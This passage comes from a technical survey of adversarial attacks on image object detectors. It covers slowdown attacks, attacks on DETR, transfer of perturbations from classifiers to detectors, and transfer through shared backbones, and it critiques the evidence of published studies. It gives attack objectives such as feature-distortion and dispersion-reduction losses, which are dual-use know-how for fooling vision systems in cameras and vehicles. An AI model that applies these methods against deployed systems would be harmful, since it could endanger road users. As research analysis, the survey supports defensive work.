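where C is the number of candidates that enter the step, B is the number of boxes that survive it, and s depends on the hardware. For small C, fixed overheads hide the effect. Since B can't exceed C, making every box survive at most doubles the time, while ten times as many candidates can take a hundred times as long.

Chen and colleagues used the gradient only to raise the detector's confidence in as many candidates as possible. Earlier attacks of this kind had also tried to shrink the false boxes and keep them apart so that more would survive. The researchers tested their attack on two small YOLOv5 models running on an Nvidia Jetson NX, a compact computer for cameras and robots. These models can produce at most 25,200 candidates per image. On the larger model, the attack produced more than 20,000 for over 90% of the images.

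Processing time on the larger model rose from about 16 milliseconds per image to about 13 times that, cutting the rate from roughly 60 images a second to fewer than five. Nguyen and colleagues give ten a second as the minimum for monitoring traffic. A detector that slow would be too slow for this task even if all its boxes were correct, and mAP would not measure the delay.

Other detector-specific attacks exploit the relations between objects. Some defences check whether the objects in a scene plausibly belong together, which can't be done with a single label. Nguyen and colleagues describe attacks that evade this check by changing the labels of several objects at once, so that the false scene is as plausible as the real one. The region proposal network is another weak point in two-stage detectors, because the second stage can't label an object that the first stage didn't propose.

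### Detectors with transformers

Overload's method can't slow down DETR, which doesn't need to remove duplicates, but ordinary classifier attacks still work on it. In *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Detection Transformers*, Nazeri, Zhao and Pisu (2024) reran the fast gradient sign method, PGD and the Carlini-Wagner attack on four versions of DETR. They used only the correct labels in the loss and ignored the boxes, which keeps the attacks close to their original form.

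The version with a ResNet-50 backbone scored 42.0 out of 100 on clean COCO photographs. The fast gradient sign method with an ε of 0.05 lowered this only to 29.3. PGD had a tighter overall limit of 10/255, or about 0.039, but lowered the score to 9.5 or 7.0, depending on its step size. The Carlini-Wagner attack lowered it to 8.7 at its strongest setting. Taking many steps evidently mattered more than the size of the perturbation, as it does for classifiers.

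Nazeri and colleagues then designed an attack specifically for DETR. It adds losses for box position and overlap, computed at every layer of the part of the transformer that produces the boxes. On COCO, the new attack lowered the score of the version with a modified ResNet-101 to 3.4, using smaller perturbations than PGD, whose best result was 6.3. But on KITTI, a dataset of driving scenes, plain PGD did more damage to all four versions.

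DETR kept more of its score under PGD than YOLOv3 did under TOG, which cut YOLOv3's COCO score from 54.16 to 3.52. This is weak evidence that transformers make detectors more robust, because the two experiments used different losses and perturbation limits. All four versions of DETR also have a convolutional backbone, so the attack may do most of its damage there, before the features reach the transformer.

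### What had to be rebuilt

The core method of the classifier attacks needed no change to work on detectors. Every gradient attack described here computes how the pixels affect a loss and changes them accordingly, and the loss usually includes label scores. Of the 23 detector attacks that Nguyen and colleagues tabulate, 20 target the detector's confidence in its labels, and fewer than half target the shape or position of boxes.

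Classifier attacks need a new loss to work on detectors, but an attacker can usually use the detector's own training loss. More elaborate attacks have not been consistently better at causing errors. PGD on the training loss matched DAG on Faster R-CNN, though with a larger perturbation, and clearly beat DPatch on YOLOv3. New objectives were necessary mainly for goals that don't exist for a classifier, such as making objects vanish, making the detector report objects that aren't there, or slowing the system down.

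Most of these experiments tested undefended detectors. Undefended classifiers fail just as badly, as ResNet-50 did under I-FGSM, so a detector's low score under PGD is weak evidence about whether detection is harder to protect than classification. Testing that would require training a classifier and a detector to resist attack and comparing how much each improves.

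## Do images altered to fool a classifier also fool object detectors?

Some do. In three studies published between 2018 and 2021, researchers computed perturbations on ordinary image classifiers and added them unchanged to the input of object detectors, which lost most of their accuracy. Earlier tests with altered stop signs and with images from standard classifier attacks had found almost no effect. Faster R-CNN, YOLO and RetinaNet were tested in both groups of studies, so the results probably differ because of the perturbations and how researchers tested them.

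### The stop-sign dispute

In 2017, Evtimov, Eykholt and colleagues altered physical stop signs so that a classifier mislabelled them. They cropped each camera frame to the sign, resized the crop and gave it to the classifier. *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (Lu, Sibai and colleagues, 2017) reports that two object detectors, YOLO and Faster R-CNN, still recognised the same signs without this cropping.

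Lu, Sibai and colleagues argued that attacking a detector is very different from attacking a classifier. The crop presents the sign to the classifier at a fixed size and position. A detector has to find the sign and can't place its box very accurately, so an adversarial pattern would have to work at many distances, viewing angles and box positions, and in different light. They saw no evidence that such patterns existed. *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors* (2017) also blames the cropping, which it describes as a poor stand-in for how a detector selects its boxes.

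Two months later, *Note on Attacking Object Detectors with Adversarial Stickers* (2017) gave evidence that such patterns do exist. Its stickers came from an attack on the YOLOv2 detector itself. In a video of a sign with the stickers on it, YOLOv2 detected the sign only when the camera was close, even though it needed just 25% confidence to report an object. The same stickers fooled Faster R-CNN in many of the frames.

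In *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors*, Eykholt and colleagues (2018) adapted their algorithm for attacking classifiers to work on detectors. They made posters and stickers that made a detector miss a real stop sign, and inconspicuous stickers that made it detect stop signs where there were none. *ShapeShifter* (2018) describes a physical attack on Faster R-CNN whose changes are large enough that a person would probably notice them.

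These replies answered the claim that a printed pattern might never fool a detector. They did not refute the narrower finding that signs altered to fool a classifier don't fool standard detectors. Eykholt and colleagues confirmed that finding when they reported that the perturbations from the earlier classifier work were insufficient for detectors. The stickers that fooled Faster R-CNN were also generated using a detector, so they are not evidence of transfer from a classifier.

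### Standard classifier attacks

Gurbaxani and Mishra (2018), in *Traits & Transferability of Adversarial Examples against Instance Segmentation & Object Detection*, repeated the test with digital images. They attacked VGG-16, ResNet-50 and ResNet-101 classifiers with the fast gradient sign method, the Carlini-Wagner attack and DeepFool, which pushes an image just across the nearest boundary between two labels. They then gave the altered images to Faster R-CNN and RetinaNet, both with ResNet-50 backbones, and saw no effect on the boxes or labels.

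Gurbaxani and Mishra blamed cropping and rescaling for the attacks' failure to fool detectors. They reasoned that a detector in effect crops the image to each box before classifying it, which destroys the perturbation. In one test, a classifier labelled an altered photograph of a dog, 224 pixels square, "tennis ball" with 75.65% confidence. Removing a single row of pixels reduced this to 50.25%, and after slightly more cropping the label changed to "golden retriever". Rotating the image by one degree also undid the attack.

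This explanation doesn't fit the detectors they used, which label boxes using features of the whole image rather than cropped pixels. Resizing the whole image before detection could still weaken a perturbation, as it did in the TOG and DAG experiments described earlier.

Gurbaxani and Mishra's own results suggest a simpler explanation, which is that the perturbations transfer poorly even between classifiers. An image that fooled ResNet-50 didn't fool the VGG-16 classifier, even though it hadn't been cropped or rotated. We therefore can't conclude much about detectors in particular from the perturbations' failure to fool them. The evidence is also limited, because Gurbaxani and Mishra show example pictures and report no mAP.

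### Attacks on internal features

The three successful studies used feature-level attacks, which disturb the output of a layer inside the classifier instead of its final label. The early and middle layers of most image networks compute edges, textures and simple shapes. A detector needs these features even if it was trained on different classes and doesn't use the classifier's "tennis ball" score. An attack that disrupts these features might therefore harm any model that depends on them.

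Naseer, Khan and colleagues (2018), in *Task-generalizable Adversarial Attack based on Perceptual Metric*, make the features of the altered image x′ as different as possible from those of the original x:

maximise ‖F_k(x′) − F_k(x)‖₂, with no pixel changed by more than ε

F_k is the output of layer k, here the seventh of VGG-16's 13 convolutional layers. The attack doesn't need a label. It starts by adding random noise, because the distance between an image and itself is zero and gives the attack no direction to follow. It then proceeds like PGD for up to 100 steps.

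The perturbed images were tested on RetinaNet with the COCO validation photographs, and a box counted as correct if it overlapped the true one by at least half. Common image filters were also used to try to remove the perturbation. Total variation minimisation, the last filter in the table, smooths an image while keeping its main edges.

| Filter applied before detection | Clean mAP | mAP, ε = 8/255 | mAP, ε = 16/255 |
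|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.78 | 22.75 | 5.16 |
| JPEG compression, quality 20 | 40.04 | 19.13 | 4.58 |
| Median filter | 43.48 | 19.59 | 5.05 |
| Total variation minimisation, stronger setting | 42.79 | 32.21 | 9.56 |

Neither JPEG compression nor the median filter helped, and total variation minimisation recovered only part of the loss. These perturbations were evidently much more robust than the one Gurbaxani and Mishra could undo by removing a few rows of pixels.

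Naseer and colleagues compared the feature-level attack with ordinary classifier attacks on classifiers, but not on RetinaNet. The classifier Inception-v3 labelled 95.3% of the clean test images correctly. Its accuracy fell to 69.4% when the perturbations came from I-FGSM on VGG-16, and to 5.1% when they came from the feature-level attack. As I-FGSM ran for longer, its perturbations transferred less well and distorted the internal features less.

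#### Dispersion Reduction

Lu, Jia and colleagues (2020), in *Enhancing Cross-Task Black-Box Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Dispersion Reduction*, flatten the features instead of pushing them away from their original values. They compare this to lowering the contrast of a photograph until the objects in it become hard to tell apart. The attack solves

minimise g(F_k(x′)), with no pixel changed by more than ε

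where g is the standard deviation of all the values in the feature map. For features a₁ to aₙ with mean ā,

g(a) = √[ Σ(aᵢ − ā)² / (n − 1) ]

Lu, Jia and colleagues justify the method with a simplified network in which the score for the correct class is a weighted sum of the features, y = w · a. If the attack moves the features a small distance α in the direction that lowers g, the score changes, up to a constant factor, by

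Δy = −α · Cov(w, a) / g(a)

When the network recognises an object, its large features tend to have large weights, so the covariance between features and weights is positive and moving the features toward their mean lowers the score. Suppose four features have the values 8, 0, 0 and 0, and the weights for "dog" are 1, 0, 0 and 0. The score is 8. Moving every feature halfway to the mean of 2 gives 5, 1, 1 and 1, and the score drops to 5.

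The argument shows only that the correct label's score falls, not that a wrong label's score ends up higher, so a classifier might still give the right label. For a detector, a lower score can be enough to make it miss an object, because detectors discard boxes whose confidence is below a threshold.

They computed perturbations on three classifiers, VGG-16, Inception-v3 and ResNet-152, with an ε of 16/255 and 100 steps. They tested the perturbations on 1,000 photographs each from COCO and PASCAL VOC. The table shows COCO results for five models, including Mask R-CNN, a version of Faster R-CNN that also outlines each object. It also includes two runs of ordinary PGD with the same ε for comparison.

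| Detector (mAP on COCO) | PGD on Inception-v3, 20 small steps | PGD on VGG-16, 100 larger steps | Dispersion Reduction on VGG-16 | Dispersion Reduction on Inception-v3 | Dispersion Reduction on ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | 46.8 | 21.6 | 19.8 | 24.2 | 22.7 |
| RetinaNet | 23.9 | 7.2 | 5.3 | 8.5 | 6.8 |
| SSD | 25.2 | 7.9 | 3.9 | 9.0 | 4.7 |
| Faster R-CNN | 27.0 | 4.9 | 2.5 | 8.3 | 2.3 |
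| Mask R-CNN | 27.5 | 5.7 | 3.2 | 9.8 | 3.0 |

The paper lists no clean scores beside these results, but the first column gives a rough lower limit for them. Faster R-CNN scored 27.0 under the weakest attack, so its clean score was presumably at least that high. If so, Dispersion Reduction on VGG-16 lowered its score by at least 24 points. The first column also serves as a partial control, because those perturbations had the same maximum size and did far less damage.

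A second experiment does have a baseline. Lu, Jia and colleagues treated each detector's output on the clean image as correct, because most ImageNet photographs have no complete set of true boxes. The clean score is therefore 100 by definition. Dispersion Reduction lowered the average score to 7.4. They used the same measure for Google Cloud Vision, a commercial service whose models they couldn't inspect. On 100 images, perturbations made on VGG-16 lowered the service's object-detection score from 100 to 32.9.

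Ordinary PGD with 100 steps also transferred well, so attacking internal features helped but wasn't essential. The paper reports an average mAP of 12.8 for Dispersion Reduction over all 30 combinations of classifier, detector and dataset, and 16.7 for the best competing method, TI-DIM. TI-DIM randomly transforms the image during the attack and averages gradients over shifted copies. But the 16.7 averages TI-DIM's results at two settings. With 100 steps of the same size as Dispersion Reduction's, TI-DIM's listed scores average 14.7, so Dispersion Reduction's advantage is about two points rather than four.

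#### A trained generator

The attacks above compute a new perturbation for every image. Nakka and Salzmann (2021), in *Learning Transferable Adversarial Perturbations*, instead trained a generator network to produce the perturbation in one pass. During training, the generator alters an image, with the changes clipped to within ε, and a fixed classifier computes features at one middle layer for the original and altered images. Training adjusts the generator's weights to increase the squared distance between the two sets of features.

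They chose a middle layer after comparing what the filters in several classifiers respond to. Filters near the input respond to colours and edges, and an attack needs a larger ε to disrupt them. Filters near the output respond to whole objects and differ more between networks. Filters in the middle had learned similar textures, even in networks with different designs. Lu, Jia and colleagues also found that attacking VGG-16's middle layers hurt detectors most.

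Nakka and Salzmann trained generators on five classifiers and tested the generators on four versions of the SSD detector with 4,952 photographs from PASCAL VOC, again with an ε of 16/255. Each score under attack in the table averages the results from the five source classifiers. GAP and CDA are earlier generators that attack the classifier's final output.

| SSD backbone | Clean mAP | GAP | CDA | Mid-level features |
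|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 68.1 | 18.3 | 19.0 | 10.1 |
| ResNet-50 | 66.1 | 16.4 | 16.0 | 11.0 |
| EfficientNet | 61.1 | 12.3 | 12.3 | 9.8 |
| MobileNet-v3 | 55.4 | 11.2 | 10.3 | 6.4 |

All three generators removed most of the detectors' accuracy, which again suggests that feature-level attacks transfer better but are not the only ones that transfer. The choice of classifier also mattered. Generators that used mid-level features reduced the average score to 5.0 when trained on DenseNet-121 and to 14.5 when trained on Inception-v3. With VGG-16, CDA did slightly better than the feature-level generator.

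The generators in the table were trained on ImageNet photographs. When Nakka and Salzmann trained them on comic-book images instead, the average score under GAP and CDA rose to 22.2 and 21.1, while the score under the feature-level generator barely changed, from 9.3 to 10.0. An attacker therefore doesn't need photographs like those the detector will process. However, the source classifiers had all been trained on ImageNet, so photographs still influenced the attack indirectly.

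### Unusual poses

In *Strike (with) a Pose*, Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018) fooled classifiers without adding any perturbation. They placed detailed 3D models of familiar objects, such as a school bus and a park bench, on a plain background, and rotated and moved them at random. Inception-v3 correctly labeled a median of only 3.09% of these poses.

They then selected poses that Inception-v3 had mislabelled with at least 90% confidence and ran YOLOv3 on them. This test covered the 13 objects that were from classes shared by both models and that YOLOv3 recognised well in normal poses. YOLOv3 failed on 75.5% of these images, compared with 19% of those that Inception-v3 had labelled correctly. The results varied greatly between objects. YOLOv3 got 4 of 1,350 school-bus images right, but 943 of 1,350 images of a pair of jeans, for which "person" counted as correct.

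This is evidence that the two models tend to fail on the same images, not that a perturbation transfers. Both were trained on photographs taken by people, who rarely photograph a bus upside down or from underneath. YOLOv3 might therefore fail on most such poses even if they hadn't been chosen for fooling Inception-v3. Inception-v3 failed on nearly all random poses, so the chosen ones may be little harder than the rest. A fairer baseline would be YOLOv3's failure rate on unselected random poses. A perturbation computed on a classifier has no such independent reason to harm a detector. Both models usually recognize the objects in the original photograph, so if the detector fails on the altered one, the added pattern is responsible.

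### Classifier patches on recent detectors

Kumar and Agarwal (2026), in *The Unseen Adversaries*, tested newer detectors with adversarial patches made for classifiers. From an existing collection, they pasted ten patches optimised against AlexNet, ResNet-18 and SqueezeNet into COCO photographs. They also tested the patches combined with the kind of noise a camera might produce.

| Detector | Clean mAP | Patch | Patch and noise | Loss from patch alone |
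|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN (ResNet-50) | 36.88 | 33.62 | 20.89 | 8.8% |
| YOLOv8 | 36.69 | 33.41 | 15.87 | 8.9% |
| YOLOv9 | 51.87 | 47.49 | 34.70 | 8.4% |
| YOLOv10 | 38.22 | 35.20 | 19.35 | 7.9% |
| YOLOv11 | 45.66 | 41.51 | 25.54 | 9.1% |

Kumar and Agarwal conclude that the combination of patch and noise transfers from classification to detection. Their detector results can't establish this, because they include no test with noise alone. If the patch costs D_p points of mAP, noise costs D_n and the two together cost D_pn, then the extra damage from combining them is

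D_pn − D_p − D_n

Faster R-CNN loses 15.99 points with the patch and noise together (D_pn) and 3.26 with the patch alone (D_p), but the loss from noise alone (D_n) is unknown. If D_n were 12.73 points, combining the two would add nothing beyond their separate effects. If it were 5 points, the combination would account for a further 7.73. The researchers' dataset contains images with noise but no patch, so they could have measured D_n.

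Even the loss of about three to four points under the patch alone may not be due to the adversarial pattern. Any patch hides part of the image and can cover an object or make the detector misplace its edges. Testing a plain grey patch, or the same patch with its pixels shuffled, would show how much of the loss comes from hiding part of the image.

The patches harmed classifiers much more than detectors. The accuracy of ResNet-50, which wasn't a source model for the patches, fell from 82.70% to 60.85%, a relative loss of 26%. Accuracy and mAP aren't directly comparable, but the weak effect on detectors fits the earlier failure of the "toaster" patch against Faster R-CNN.

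None of these detectors is a pure transformer, and patches are only one kind of attack. The other 2026 experiments described earlier didn't test transfer from classifiers, because their perturbations came from a segmentation network or from other detectors. The strong classifier-to-detector results therefore all concern models from 2021 or earlier.

### Why the results disagree

The size of the perturbation explains part of the disagreement. In Naseer and colleagues' tests, RetinaNet lost 31 points at an ε of 8/255 and nearly 49 at 16/255. DeepFool and the Carlini-Wagner attack look for the smallest change that fools the source classifier, which leaves little margin for fooling another model. Gurbaxani and Mishra give an ε of 0.3 for the fast gradient sign method but don't state the pixel scale. This would be nearly five times 16/255 if pixel values run from 0 to 1, but less than a third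 of one brightness level if they run from 0 to 255. Size can't explain why the altered stop signs failed, since their alterations were plainly visible.

At a fixed ε, an attack's settings and objective also affect how well it transfers. When Lu, Jia and colleagues increased PGD from 20 steps to 100 and made each step four times as large, the average mAP over the same 30 combinations fell from 31.5 to 20.7. Switching from PGD to Dispersion Reduction lowered it further, but by less. Gurbaxani and Mishra aimed two of their three attacks at a particular wrong label, whereas all the successful attacks only had to disrupt the output. Targeted perturbations generally transfer less well than untargeted ones, as Naseer and colleagues point out.

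Resolution explains the digital test results less well than Gurbaxani and Mishra suggest. Lu, Jia and colleagues also made their adversarial images at classifier sizes, 224 or 299 pixels square, and these still worked on detectors. A strong perturbation may survive resizing, even though resizing can destroy a fragile one. TI-DIM averages gradients over shifted copies of the image, and its performance supports the view of Lu, Sibai and colleagues that a perturbation needs to tolerate changes in position.

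The measures also differ. mAP can fall moderately over a whole dataset even if the boxes look unchanged in a few example pictures. Even a large fall in mAP doesn't mean that a detector will miss a particular stop sign. A car's camera records the sign in many frames as the car approaches, and the car may need to detect it in only a few of them to stop in time.

Finally, all the feature-level results come from digital images, in which the researchers controlled every pixel. A physical attack would also have to fool the detector after the image was printed and then photographed from different distances and in different light. None of the three groups tested this, so their results don't contradict what Lu, Sibai and colleagues found with real signs.

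## Does a shared backbone make perturbations carry over between vision tasks?

Perturbations usually transfer better between models that share a backbone, even if one model detects objects and the other does a different task. The effect is too weak to predict which source model's perturbations will harm a given detector most, because perturbations from some source models transfer badly to every other model. Most of the experiments can't show whether sharing a layer design is enough or whether the models must also start from the same trained weights.

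### Segmentation networks and detectors

The oldest evidence comes from *Adversarial Examples for Semantic Segmentation and Object Detection* (2017), which tested both segmentation networks and Faster R-CNN detectors. Segmentation is usually scored by mean intersection over union (mIOU). For each class, this metric divides the number of pixels with that label in both the network's output and the correct answer by the number with that label in either, then averages the ratios over the classes.

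The table shows each model's score under perturbations that DAG computed on the model named in the first column.

| Source of perturbation | VGG-16 detector (mAP) | ZFNet detector (mAP) | VGG-16 segmentation (mIOU) | AlexNet segmentation (mIOU) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.88 | 56.83 | 54.87 | 35.73 |
| VGG-16 detector | 7.17 | 54.96 | 43.06 | 34.53 |
| ZFNet detector | 66.63 | 5.14 | 51.94 | 31.74 |
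| VGG-16 segmentation | 56.33 | 55.24 | 4.10 | 33.99 |
| AlexNet segmentation | 68.62 | 55.61 | 54.08 | 4.04 |

Perturbations made against the VGG-16 segmentation network lowered the VGG-16 detector's score by 12.55 points, while those made against the ZFNet detector lowered it by only 2.25, so sharing a backbone mattered more than sharing a task. Comparing the VGG-16 and AlexNet segmentation networks is cleaner, because they did the same task and their perturbations had similar average sizes (0.0029 and 0.0026, with brightness scaled from 0 to 1). The perturbations made against the AlexNet network lowered the VGG-16 detector's score by only 0.26 points.

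Transfer was much stronger when the models shared both backbone and task. Perturbations from a ZFNet detector trained on VOC 2007 lowered the score of another ZFNet detector, trained on VOC 2007 and 2012, from 61.07 to 22.15. Those training sets overlap, so the experiment also included two ZFNet detectors with no training photographs in common. Perturbations from each still lowered the other's score, from 56.03 to 25.40 in one direction and from 58.70 to 30.41 in the other, so shared photographs can't explain most of the transfer.

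Perturbations might carry over between vision tasks because the models share starting weights. Faster R-CNN and segmentation networks of this kind normally start from the weights of an ImageNet classifier. The two VGG-16 models in the table probably started from the same VGG-16 weights, and the ZFNet detectors from the same ZFNet weights. The paper attributes the strong transfer to architecture, but its experiments varied architecture and starting weights together.

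Weak transfer between backbones can also help an attacker. If a perturbation made for one backbone barely affects another, adding the perturbations made for each should fool both models. The sum of the perturbations from a ZFNet and a VGG-16 detector lowered those detectors to 3.98 and 7.00. The sum from all four models in the table lowered R-FCN, a ResNet-101 detector that was not a source, from 80.20 to 64.52, while the best single source lowered it only to 73.86. The summed perturbation was larger (0.0040), which may explain some of the difference, and this test had only 110 images.

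### Eleven models on driving scenes

Chen and colleagues ran a broader test in 2026. They wanted to catch attacks by checking whether an object detector and an instance segmentation model, which outlines each object separately, detect the same objects. They therefore needed to know when one perturbation would fool both.

The study used six detectors and five instance segmentation models, all fine-tuned on BDD100k, a collection of driving scenes. It attacked each model on 1,000 photographs with 40-step PGD at ε = 16/255, then ran every model on all eleven sets of altered images. Most of the models had a ResNet backbone with 50 or 101 layers. Two had Swin-T, a transformer that relates parts of the image within small windows, and one had another transformer, PVT. The table shows mAP for five of the targets.

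| Source of perturbation | Faster R-CNN, ResNet-50 | Faster R-CNN, ResNet-101 | Faster R-CNN, Swin-T | Mask R-CNN, ResNet-50 | Mask2Former, Swin-T |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.2 | 30.3 | 31.8 | 19.8 | 21.0 |
| Faster R-CNN, ResNet-50 | 0.18 | 7.5 | 17.0 | 1.5 | 9.4 |
| Faster R-CNN, Swin-T | 18.4 | 18.5 | 1.5 | 10.1 | 7.1 |
| RetinaNet, ResNet-50 | 0.34 | 3.2 | 11.5 | 0.6 | 7.3 |
| Mask R-CNN, ResNet-50 | 8.8 | 14.5 | 20.7 | 0.01 | 9.7 |
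| Mask2Former, Swin-T | 24.7 | 25.0 | 22.4 | 13.4 | 2.8 |

The attack on Faster R-CNN with ResNet-50 lowered the score of Mask R-CNN with the same backbone from 19.8 to 1.5, but lowered that of Faster R-CNN with Swin-T only from 31.8 to 17.0. From results like these, Chen and colleagues concluded that the backbone matters more for transfer than the rest of the model. Faster R-CNN and Mask R-CNN also have similar heads, but a similar head is evidently not necessary for transfer, because perturbations from RetinaNet, which has a different head, lowered Mask R-CNN's score even further, to 0.6.

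The results for ResNet-101 suggest that shared starting weights aren't necessary for transfer either. ResNet-101 has 51 more convolutional layers than ResNet-50, so the two can't start from the same complete set of trained weights. Perturbations made on the ResNet-50 version of Faster R-CNN still lowered the ResNet-101 version's score from 30.3 to 7.5.

The results for Swin-T seem to contradict the conclusion about backbones. The attack on Mask2Former, which also uses Swin-T, left Faster R-CNN with Swin-T at 22.4. Attacks on two models with ResNet-50 backbones transferred better, with Mask R-CNN as the source leaving it at 20.7 and RetinaNet at 11.5.

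However, Mask2Former was a weak source against every detector. The attack was relatively weak even on Mask2Former itself, which kept a score of 2.8, while nine of the other ten models fell below 0.2 under direct attack. To separate the effect of the backbone from the strength of the source, we can compare each source's effect on different targets. Mask2Former's perturbations lowered the score of Faster R-CNN with Swin-T by 9.4 points, and the scores of the other five detectors by between 4.9 and 5.6 points each.

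A calculation with two sources and two targets shows the same thing. Let D(s, t) be the number of points that target t loses under perturbations from source s. The sources are Mask R-CNN with ResNet-50 (M) and Mask2Former with Swin-T (M2), and the targets are the ResNet-50 and Swin-T versions of Faster R-CNN (R and S). The average losses are

same backbone: [D(M, R) + D(M2, S)] / 2 = (21.4 + 9.4) / 2 = 15.4

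different backbone: [D(M, S) + D(M2, R)] / 2 = (11.1 + 5.5) / 2 = 8.3

In this small comparison, sharing a backbone nearly doubled the damage. A weak source or a robust target can't explain the difference, because each source and each target appears once in both averages. Attacking in the other direction gave a consistent result: perturbations made on Faster R-CNN with Swin-T cut the scores of the four ResNet segmentation models by about half and Mask2Former's by two thirds.

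All eleven models were trained on BDD100k, which may have increased transfer between all of them. The detectors had 70,000 training images and the segmentation models 7,000, so comparing the two tasks also means comparing different training sets. Perturbations from RetinaNet with ResNet-50 lowered the score of Faster R-CNN with ResNet-50 to 0.34, while those from Mask R-CNN with ResNet-50 lowered it only to 8.8. The head, the task or the training data could be responsible for this difference. Mask2Former's perturbations caused a loss of roughly five points on most detectors. Random noise of the same size might cause part of that loss, but the results don't include this test.

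Transfer between different backbones was much stronger here than in 2017, probably because the perturbations were larger. DAG's perturbations had an average size of less than one brightness level out of 255, whereas PGD could change every pixel by up to 16. When Chen and colleagues lowered the limit from 16/255 to 4/255 in the attack on Faster R-CNN with ResNet-50, Faster R-CNN's score rose from 0.18 to 18.7 and Mask R-CNN's from 1.5 to 13.4.

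Two models that share a backbone can still fail in different ways. On images altered to attack Faster R-CNN, that model reported many more false objects than Mask R-CNN did, particularly riders and motorcycles. The check for disagreement between models therefore worked best on pairs with similar backbones, where it separated altered from clean images almost perfectly. Chen and colleagues then designed an attack that fooled both models and also pushed their outputs toward agreement, which made the check somewhat less reliable but did not defeat it.

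### A classifier with the detector's backbone

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Demiguise Attack*, tested transfer from four classifiers to two detectors, one of which had the same backbone as one of the classifiers. Their attack measures the size of a perturbation by perceptual distance, which compares a VGG network's internal features for the original and altered images. It can therefore change pixels a great deal if those features stay similar. One version is based on the Carlini-Wagner attack and minimises

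λ · D(x, x′) + f(x′)

where D is the perceptual distance, f falls as the classifier moves towards a wrong label, and λ sets the balance. The other is based on MI-FGSM, an iterated fast gradient sign method that carries over part of the gradient from earlier steps.

The experiment tested 1,000 ImageNet photographs on YOLOv3 and on a Faster R-CNN with a ResNet-50 backbone. The attack counted as successful if the detector mislabelled the image's contents or reported nothing. The table gives success rates in percent.

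| Source classifier | Carlini-Wagner version, Faster R-CNN | Carlini-Wagner version, YOLOv3 | MI-FGSM version, Faster R-CNN | MI-FGSM version, YOLOv3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 47.8 | 25.0 | 82.7 | 89.8 |
| VGG-19 | 78.2 | 78.8 | 82.5 | 89.5 |
| Inception-v3 | 78.2 | 78.2 | 82.4 | 89.1 |
| MobileNet-v2 | 78.3 | 78.0 | 82.6 | 89.1 |

With the Carlini-Wagner version, ResNet-50 was the worst of the four source classifiers against Faster R-CNN, which shares its backbone. Wang and colleagues inferred that a common backbone doesn't necessarily improve transfer. But ResNet-50 was also the worst source against YOLOv3, which has a different backbone. Its perturbations succeeded almost twice as often on Faster R-CNN as on YOLOv3, while those from the other three classifiers succeeded about equally often on both. As with Mask2Former, the source was weak overall but more effective against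 the model that shared its backbone.

The Carlini-Wagner version may have found smaller perturbations for ResNet-50 than for the other classifiers, but Wang and colleagues don't give the sizes.

The backbone made no visible difference with the MI-FGSM version, perhaps because the perturbations were so large that nearly every image that could fail did, whatever the source. The limit was 0.4, which is 102 brightness levels if pixel values run from 0 to 1, or about 23 if the limit applies after the usual rescaling of the input. Both are well above 16 levels.

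The success rates may also include errors that the attack didn't cause. Faster R-CNN was trained on COCO, which lacks many ImageNet categories, so the detector might mislabel or miss some objects even in the clean photographs. The results include no clean baseline to show how often this happened.

### Attacks computed on a published backbone

A company may fine-tune a public backbone for its own task and keep the resulting model private. An attacker can download the same backbone and compute perturbations on it. This setting tests the effect of shared weights more directly, because the private model started from that backbone.

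Arakelyan, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2025), in *With Great Backbones Comes Great Adversarial Transferability*, tried this with image classifiers. Their "backbone attack" needs no labels and no knowledge of the target's head. It uses PGD to solve

maximise 1 − cos(B(x′), B(x)), with no pixel changed by more than ε

where B(x) is the list of features that the backbone computes for image x. The cosine is 1 if the two lists point in the same direction, so the attack turns the features away from their original direction.

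The researchers trained 352 classifiers from 21 public backbones, including ResNets and transformers, on four collections of photographs. Some training runs adjusted the whole network, and others adjusted only the new classification layers. For comparison, they also computed perturbations on proxy models, which were other classifiers built from the target's backbone. A proxy might, for instance, have the same training data as the target but a different number of added layers.

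The backbone attack transferred better than almost all the proxy attacks and approached the success of a white-box attack. The success of the proxy attacks depended most on whether the target's builders had fine-tuned the whole network. If they had trained only the last layers, the target's backbone still computed exactly the features that the attacker had disrupted. Full fine-tuning made the proxy attacks much less effective.

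Arakelyan and colleagues also report that their attack beat a strong black-box attack, but they allowed the black-box attack only ten queries per image. They note that such attacks usually need 1,000 to 100,000 queries.

They also compared knowing the backbone's weights with knowing everything about the target's training except the weights. They trained two sets of classifiers with the same settings except for batch size, then used one set as proxies for the other. The backbone attack worked at least as well as attacks using these proxies. But both sets started from the same ResNet-50 weights, so the proxies lacked only the target's final, fine-tuned weights. To separate the effect of shared weights from that of a shared design, they would have needed proxies built on a ResNet-50 with different starting weights.

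#### From a pre-trained transformer to a detector

Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Downstream Transfer Attack*, included a detector among their targets. Their source models were vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and keep a list of features, called a token, for each patch. The attack lowers the average similarity between the clean and altered tokens at layer k:

S_k(x, x′) = (1/|T|) Σₜ cos( f_k(x)ₜ , f_k(x′)ₜ )

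Here T is the set of tokens and f_k(x)ₜ is token t at layer k. In tests on classifiers, a lower similarity on the pre-trained model went with a higher success rate on the fine-tuned one. The attacker can therefore use this number to choose which layers to attack without access to the target:

1. Attack the first layer for three steps. If the average similarity falls below 0.25, keep the result.
2. Otherwise, start again and attack all layers from a third of the way through the network to the end.
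3. Find the four layers where the similarity fell furthest.
4. Start again and attack only those four.

The choice of layer matters because the most vulnerable layers depend on how the backbone was trained. They were the first layers in a transformer trained by masked autoencoding (MAE), which involves reconstructing hidden parts of images, and the last layers in one trained with labels.

The detector was ViTDet, fine-tuned on COCO from an MAE transformer. Zheng and colleagues also attacked UPerNet, a segmentation network with the same kind of backbone. They compared their attack with Naseer and colleagues' feature-level attack and with PAP, a universal perturbation computed on the pre-trained model.

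| Attack on the pre-trained backbone | ViTDet (mAP) | UPerNet (mIOU) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51.5 | 48.13 |
| Feature-level attack by Naseer and colleagues | 45.8 | 23.95 |
| PAP | 35.7 | 17.45 |
| Downstream Transfer Attack | 35.6 | 15.54 |

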